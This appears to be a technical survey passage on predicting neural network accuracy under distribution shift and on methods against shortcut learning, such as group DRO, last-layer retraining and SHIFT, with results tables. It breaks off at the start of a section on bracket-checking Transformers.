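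### Agreement instead of labels

To fit the accuracy line, researchers need labels for the new data, and with those labels they could simply measure accuracy. Baek and colleagues found a way around this problem. For pairs of neural networks, they plotted how often the two gave the same answer on new data against how often they did so on familiar data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one, which they called agreement-on-the-line. Agreement requires no labels, so the method, ALine-S, takes four steps:

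1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the original source.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the original data and on the unlabelled new data.
3. Apply the probit to the agreement rates and fit a line to find a and b.
4. Use a and b to convert each network's original accuracy into a predicted accuracy on the new data.

For example, if the agreement line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.6, a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data is again predicted to have 81% accuracy on the new images. If the line fits poorly in step 3, the prediction may be unreliable.

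A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's distance from the line. For networks h and h′, write A for the average of their probit accuracies and G for the probit of their agreement. The method assumes

A_new = G_new + a · (A_old − G_old)

If two networks agree less on the new data than the line predicts, the method lowers their estimated accuracies. Each equation gives only an average for a pair, so the method combines the equations for all pairs and solves for the individual accuracies by least squares. This requires at least three networks.

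Baek and colleagues compared their methods with several others. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) starts by choosing a threshold on familiar data. If a network is right on 90% of familiar images, the threshold is set so that 90% of them have confidence scores above it. If only 78% of new images score above the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 78%. The table shows the average error of each method in percentage points:

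| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Mean confidence | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another retest | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

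The 66.2 is so far from the other entries that it may be a mistake. ALine-D was usually the best method, but ATC did better on ImageNet-V2 and mean confidence did slightly better on the wildlife camera images. Among the shifts with a clear line, ALine-D had its largest error on CIFAR-10.2, the only one where the slopes for accuracy and agreement clearly differed. ATC was less reliable for weak networks, while ALine-D worked about equally well for weak and strong ones.

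The method can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of many separately trained networks. With these checkpoints, ALine-D had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. But the match between the agreement and accuracy lines appears only for neural networks. The two lines differed for random forests and other older methods, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

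The networks also have to make different enough mistakes, which is harder to achieve when they all start from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways to vary the fine-tuning of such models, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. Only random starting weights in the final layer reliably produced matching lines. When the runs differed only in the order or selection of training examples, the networks agreed too often on new data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy when the final layer's starting weights were random, and 37.0% when only the order of the data varied.

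### Where the lines break

When the training data contain a shortcut, the accuracy line can become a curve. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which typically 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. They tested the models on an equal mixture of the two. Some datasets contained a shortcut. For example, cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and the minority group was the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. On these datasets, minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a crescent, even on probit axes. On datasets with a rare group but no shortcut, the plot was curved on ordinary axes but straight on probit axes.

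A controlled experiment supports the view that shortcuts cause the bend. The researchers fixed the number of training images, the class balance and the sizes of the two groups, and varied only how strongly the group correlated with the label. The relation became more curved as this correlation grew stronger.

On part of such a curve, improving a model's ordinary score lowers its score on new data. Suppose one model is right on 90% of the majority group and 50% of the minority group, and another is right on 95% and 40%. The second model scores higher on data that are 90% majority (89.5% against 86%) but lower on an equal mixture (67.5% against 70%).

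Agreement between networks overestimates their accuracy when they rely on the same shortcut. For example, two networks that use the background to identify animals may both call an indoor dog a cat, and so agree on a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues found that the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve on all three datasets with shortcuts, and almost exactly on it for the three without.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the usual trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data are less accurate on new data. A model can use irrelevant features to memorise mislabelled examples, with little effect on its accuracy on familiar data, and then make mistakes when those features change. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, linear classifiers must have a large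 error on new data.

### Ten predictors on 29 datasets

The broadest recent comparison of these methods is *ODP-Bench* by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), which covers ten predictors, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. All but two of the datasets contain images. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each predictor ordered the models on a dataset:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

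Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's predicted and true ranks. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a completely reversed one gives −1. Like an ordinary correlation, the rank correlation is unaffected by errors that shift every prediction equally.

The four predictors that did relatively well overall were ATC, agreement, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network keeps its answer after a slight change to the image. COTT compares the mix of predicted labels on new data with the true mix on familiar data. The last column counts how many of the ten predictors had a correlation above 0.7.

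| New data | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
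| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Each of the last three datasets tests models on a single subgroup, usually the one on which they do worst: water birds photographed on land, blond men, and women with disease visible on a chest X-ray. In CelebA's training data, blond hair is correlated with being female, so networks confidently label blond men as not blond. Predicting accuracy from confidence then gives an estimate that is too high, because the most confident errors are counted as evidence of good performance.

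Yu and colleagues checked whether testing one subgroup at a time was enough to cause the problem. They predicted accuracy separately for each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These subgroups had no strong shortcut, and the average correlation for five predictors was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category. This suggests that shortcuts explain much of the failure.

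COTT was not among the five, and its failure probably has an additional cause. Everyone in the blond-men subgroup has the label "blond", while most people in the familiar data do not. A network that wrongly answers "not blond" for nearly every blond man therefore produces a mix of labels close to that of the familiar data, and COTT gives it a good score. This produces a strong correlation in the wrong direction, so someone using COTT to choose a model would tend to choose a bad one.

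These methods handled the new backgrounds in NICO++ much more easily than these subgroups, even though the backgrounds also changed the images considerably. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is mainly a covariate shift, with little change in how the label depends on the image. So the size of a shift alone doesn't determine whether these methods work.

### Whether benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the many benchmarks with a strong positive correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on new data may contain few harmful shortcuts. To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, a benchmark must include a shift that makes the shortcut harmful. Models that gain ordinary accuracy by using the shortcut will then lose accuracy on the new data, which works against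 a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks still show that correlation, so the researchers call them misspecified for testing reliance on shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with collapsed lungs. X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. If the new hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, the network will still do well there, and a better tube detector will score higher at both hospitals. Testing on the new hospital's images would reveal the problem only if they included enough untreated patients.

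A benchmark that doesn't test shortcuts can still help predict accuracy under the shifts it contains. A common interpretation of the lines is that harmful shortcuts are rare in real deployments, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can conceal them. Suppose a test has 700 ordinary images and 300 on which a shortcut fails. One model is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, for 74% overall. Another is right on 90% and 50%, so its overall accuracy is higher, at 78%, even though the shortcut does it more damage.

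OODSelect is a search method for finding groups of test images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test images. A search like this can also turn up chance patterns, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the groups were large and their images had recognisable features in common.

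### Predicting transfer from the shape of activations

The predictors described so far all need at least unlabelled examples of the new data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network's activations on familiar images could predict its performance on classes it had never seen. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*.

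They trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the training settings and random seeds. All scored between 88% and 95% on the ordinary test. To test them on new classes, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer activations, using labelled images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. This accuracy measures how useful the network's features are for a new task, whereas the retests measured how accurately the original network classified new images.

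For each familiar class, the activations form a cloud of points, with one point per image. A simple measure of how many directions the cloud spreads in is the participation ratio:

D = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance of the points along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, D is 10. If three directions have variances of 8, 1 and 1, D is 100/66, or about 1.5. The researchers also used a related measure, effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. A third measure, utility, is low when training has compressed the clouds without making the classes much easier to separate.

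Networks with higher effective dimension and utility tended to do better on new classes. This correlation was strong across architectures, while ordinary test accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance on new classes. Compressing each class into fewer directions helps a network separate the classes it knows, but may discard details that distinguish new ones. The researchers did not test this by changing the dimension directly. An untrained network also has high dimension and performs badly, so the measure is useful only for comparing networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

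The best evidence of its practical value comes from published ImageNet networks with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always scored higher on ImageNet. For 14 architectures where the two measures gave a clear result, the researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers, cars and skin lesions. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), and they report 37% for predictions based on ImageNet accuracy. In one architecture, RegNet X 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on cars from 54.0% to 40.5%. The newer weights also had a lower effective dimension, 9.2 compared with 11.4.

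Another simple rule, always choosing the older weights, would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), which makes the 73% less impressive. The older weights also scored better on the measures for 13 of the 14 architectures. Eight of the architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and for the largest network, a Transformer called ViT-H/14, the measures were right on only one of the nine tasks. The correlation did not extend to corrupted images of familiar classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

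## Training against shortcuts: birds classified by their backgrounds

Waterbirds, one of the datasets on which most accuracy predictors failed, is also a standard test for methods that try to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe how they built it. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a picture of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land:

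| Training images | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that reads only the background is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on all 240 images in the two rare groups. Worst-group accuracy exposes the problem. For a classifier f and groups g, it is

WGA(f) = min_g P(f(x) = y | x belongs to g)

The background classifier's worst-group accuracy is 0%. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure accuracy.

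Real networks behave somewhere between the two rules. With standard settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% when the groups were in their training proportions, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all n training images:

min_θ (1/n) Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

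The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of this average, so a network can do badly on them at little cost. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the largest one:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × that group's loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them to update the network. If two groups have equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 1, the new weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the next update gives more weight to the group with the larger loss.

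With standard settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to only 76.9%. On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Both kinds of training fitted the training images almost perfectly. If a network has memorised every image, the loss is near zero in every group, so minimising the highest group loss changes little.

The researchers therefore made memorising harder. They raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength, which lifted worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% with group DRO. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered it to 21.3%, because a network trained this way that can't fit every example fits the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, and worst-group accuracy was 86.0% with group DRO and 6.7% with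 ordinary training.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often during training. The table compares worst-group accuracy after the researchers tuned each method. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the shortcut is that words such as "never" often accompany contradictions.

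| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling accounts for most of the gain on the images but does slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentences. Both remedies also benefited from having their settings chosen on validation data that, for Waterbirds, had the same even split of backgrounds as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder with skewed validation data.

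### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a method that needs no list of shortcuts. It requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in all of them. Write Φ for the part of the network that computes features, w for the classifier on top and R_e for the average loss in environment e. The objective is

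min_{Φ,w} Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version multiplies the network's output by a number, w, which is fixed at 1. It adds a penalty for any environment in which changing w slightly would reduce the loss:

min_Φ Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The main demonstration is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that bases its predictions on the digit and identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label on 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

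Ordinary training favours colour, which is right 85% of the time on average in training. But a classifier that uses colour should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no single colour-based classifier has the lowest loss in both. A classifier that uses the digit's shape should be 75% confident in each. Test accuracy was about 17% with ordinary training and about 67% with invariant risk minimization.

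The practical version does not reliably find such features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a simplified problem in which one bit stands for shape and another for colour. In some settings, the solution that minimises the practical objective still uses colour and should do worse than ordinary training. Neural networks on the corresponding versions of Colored MNIST also used colour, although they did no worse than with ordinary training.

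Broader tests gave little reason to prefer specialised methods of this kind. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven image datasets, each containing several domains, such as photographs and sketches. Researchers train a model on some domains and test it on another. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched the best methods across all seven datasets.

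*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed benchmark, argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who faces an unseen domain has no labelled images from it, so tuning a method's settings on the test domain gives it an advantage it would not have in practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) similarly attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

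Newer methods have modest leads over ordinary training. On the PACS images, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimization and 87.3% for the best method. It scored 7.7 points higher than ordinary training on cartoons but 0.4 points lower on sketches. A stronger base network could produce a gain of this size as easily as a better training objective.

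These benchmarks may also have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that their domains are not well separated, and that CLIP does well on them without further training, possibly because similar images were in its training data.

DomainBed's results are consistent with the gains on Waterbirds. Group DRO is trained with a group label for every image and examples of every group in the test set. Methods for unseen domains have neither, and many of their benchmarks may contain few harmful shortcuts.

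### The network had already learned the bird

Group DRO retrains the whole network, which makes sense if the shortcut has kept the network from learning what a waterbird looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether it had. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey:

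| Birds on their usual background in training | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On images without a background, even the network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. The shortcut had hardly affected what the network learned about birds, but it had affected how the network used that information.

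The last layer of a classifier adds up the features with a weight for each. In an invented example, the bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for plain grey. Suppose the last layer computes

score = 1 × bird + 2 × background

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. A waterbird on grey scores 1 and the network gets it right. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the network gets it wrong. Changing the weights to 2 and 0.2 corrects the answer without changing either feature. Real networks behave roughly like this on Waterbirds, since the score for a whole image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

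Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced only the last layer, training a new one on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method did about as well as group DRO on CelebA (88.3% against 88.9%) and worse on MultiNLI (74.7% against 77.7%).

The new last layer works as a probe, but the researchers also replaced the original last layer with it, so the network then used the information the probe had found.

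The bird networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, where they could have learned about birds before they saw Waterbirds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images made of two stacked pictures. The top picture showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom picture showed one of two classes that were harder to tell apart, such as cars and trucks. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the harder feature when the bottom classes were two other digits or two garments, but much less well when they were cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label on 99% of training images, a new last layer worked well for all three pairs.

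Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard key attributes in their later layers, so a new last layer may also lack the features it needs. Retraining a classifier on features selected from every layer improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Retraining the last layer also only partly reduced a network's reliance on texture. On images whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another, an ImageNet network chose the object suggested by the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

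### Finding the shortcut with relevance maps

To build balanced data, a developer has to know what the shortcut is. One way to look for it is with a relevance map, a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. If z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, the relevance of unit i is

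R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

For example, if two units contributed 3 and 1 to a "waterbird" score of 4, their relevances are 3 and 1. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, and so on back to the pixels, whose relevances add up to 4.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) demonstrate this on a network that recognises smiles. They added a watermark to every face and usually made it bolder on smiling faces. The maps highlighted the watermark, and on some faces the mouth contributed little to the prediction.

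Each map describes only one decision, and many decisions may look sensible even when the network also uses a shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore computes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones for a person to interpret. In a test on the digit 0, half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps formed two groups, one where the network had used the colour and one where it had used the shape.

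Labelling groups with SpRAy worked well only for simple shortcuts. On synthetic images of a small square, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, nearly all the group labels were right. On the faces with watermarks, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy labelled as unsmiling people with a bold watermark were labelled correctly. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, SpRAy found no usable groups, and the maps tended to cluster by background colour, which may have been another accidental shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand.

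### A comparison with eight images per rare group

Delzer and Bender used these tools to compare two kinds of remedies when data are scarce. The conventional remedies were group DRO and last-layer retraining, and the others were three methods that depend on explanations of the network.

Two of the explanation-based methods begin by finding the direction v in activation space that goes with the shortcut, using images of one class with and without it. The projection method (P-ClArC) then removes differences along that direction. If v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut, it replaces each activation a with

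a′ = a − v (v·(a − z))

The penalty method (RR-ClArC) trains the network further instead of editing its activations. It adds a loss term that increases the more a small change along v would change the output.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no such direction, edits each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then labels the edited image. If the prediction changed to "smiling" because the edit made the watermark bolder, the teacher still labels the image "not smiling", and CFKD adds it to the training data with that label. This produces more examples of the rare groups.

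Most of the tests used 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each. The exception was a set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in five of the nine tests and the mean over all nine. The conventional methods and the two direction-based ones received true group labels.

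| Test | No remedy | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiles | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
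| Mean of nine tests | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The explanation-based methods did better overall, though the projection method only matched group DRO on this measure. CFKD had the highest mean but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% in a second version of the tissue test. The researchers could not determine why, because it takes an expert to judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

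Some of the study's choices favoured CFKD, which Bender had helped to devise. The teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had no held-out images and had to reuse training images. The network already classified most of these correctly, so there were almost no errors to learn from. Last-layer retraining was the best method on the follicles, where the smallest group was much larger.

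All the methods that used group labels had trouble with the tiny validation set. When a group has only two images, one lucky answer changes its accuracy by 50 percentage points. In one of the hair tests, applying the projection after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but applying it after the sixth scored best on the test images. Labels from SpRAy made the choice even less reliable. On the follicles, they reduced the penalty method's average accuracy across groups from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

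### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

Last-layer retraining and group DRO cannot work if a rare group has no examples. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this case in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They trained a classifier on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well.

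The classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Rewrite the model's activations as features, using sparse autoencoders.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answer. For a feature with value h and a classifier score m, deleting the feature changes the score by roughly −h × ∂m/∂h.
3. Have a person read the texts on which each influential feature is active, and mark the features that concern gender rather than profession.
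4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the model runs.

On biographies balanced by gender and profession, the original classifier's accuracy was about 62%. Deleting the features raised it to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the same skewed data, with the features still deleted, raised it to about 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The person never saw labeled examples of female professors or male nurses, but had to know that gender should not matter.

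The method depends on the autoencoder having separate features for the shortcut and the task, which is easier to achieve for gendered words than for a subtle difference in writing style. Deleting features helped much less in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested seven remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Zeroing shortcut features raised accuracy on unseen datasets by only 0.7 percentage points. Researchers have also tried blocking chosen features while fine-tuning a language model, rather than deleting them afterwards.

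### What each method must know in advance

These methods all require some information about the shortcut or the groups, but they require it in different forms:

| Method | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training image |
| Invariant risk minimization | The environment of every example, with a shortcut whose strength varies between environments |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a smaller set that includes every group |
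| SpRAy | A person who can recognise a shortcut in clusters of maps |
| Projection and penalty methods | Images of one class, labelled as having the shortcut or not |
| CFKD | A teacher who can label edited images correctly |
| SHIFT | A person who can tell which features should not matter, and a suitable sparse autoencoder |

Group DRO can still help when the group information is somewhat inexact. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO with a label for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

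Leaving a group out altogether is more serious. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that in any population with at least two groups, there is a group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already solves the group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution to that problem has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does. A hospital that uses group DRO to protect the patient groups it has listed may make its model worse for one it left out, though the proof does not imply that every omission does harm.

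Some methods advertised as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings. Gourabathina and colleagues designed MARLA, which can work without group labels. It runs an ordinary network on held-out examples and weights each one by exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the true label. With γ = 3, an example with p = 0.1 counts 11 times as much as one with p = 0.9. MARLA then finds the directions in which the weighted activations vary most and learns a correction to the output that uses only those directions.

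Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 percentage points of the best method on the other two. On intensive-care records, it reached 78.2%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training. This approach can only correct errors that appear in the held-out data. Like the other remedies here, it gives no certified robustness, meaning a proven limit on how much a network's output can change.

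### Shortcuts in large vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, learn from far more varied data than 4,795 pictures of birds. Nobody can list all the shortcuts in such data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 errors. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that a shortcut could explain, such as calling the weather rainy in a sunny picture because someone is holding an umbrella.

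For each of the 194 remaining cases, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has one real image and ten synthetic ones for each shortcut.

All 15 models tested scored below chance on the real images. The best reached 37.9%, whereas guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the real images were below chance partly because the researchers chose only questions that had already fooled GPT-4o. But OpenAI's o3, which wasn't used to select the questions, also scored only 29.0% on the real images and 50.0% on the synthetic ones, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier,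 so current models may score differently.

Warning a model about misleading features helped somewhat. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the real images from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25.0%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion weights, on some of the shortcuts and tested it on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Real images, unseen shortcuts | Ordinary questions |
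|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Real images with shortcuts | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining correct only the shortcuts a developer has identified, whereas this improvement carried over to shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to rely more on the whole scene. It may also have learned a cruder rule, such as avoiding the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in nearly all the synthetic examples. This would also help explain the 14-point loss on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

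## Bracket-checking Transformers whose attention predicts their rule

Researchers can try to tell from a network's activations which generalization rule it follows, instead of retraining it to avoid a shortcut. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small Transformers that check brackets. They predicted each model's rule from its attention on strings like those it was trained on, then compared the prediction with the model's answers to strings on which the possible rules disagree. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had reported an early version of the experiment in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

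### Two rules with the same training labels

Each input is a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets, and the model answers true or false. The depth at position j is the number of opening brackets up to that point minus the number of closing ones:

d(j) = opening(j) − closing(j)

Under the counting rule, a string of length n is true if d(n) = 0. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never goes below zero, because a negative depth means a closing bracket has no opening bracket before it to match. In `())(()`, for example, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The string has three brackets of each kind, so it is true under the counting rule, but it is false under the nesting rule because the third bracket is unmatched.

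| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training and ordinary test |
| `((()` | False | False | Training and ordinary test |
| `())(()` | True | False | Out-of-distribution test |

Each model trained on 200,000 different strings and saw each one five times. Half were properly nested and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the two rules always gave the same label. The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were not properly nested. The researchers scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that always follows it scores 100% and one that always counts scores 0%.

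The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders. The largest models had about 153,000 weights. All 270 models scored at least 99% on the ordinary test.

### The rules the models learned

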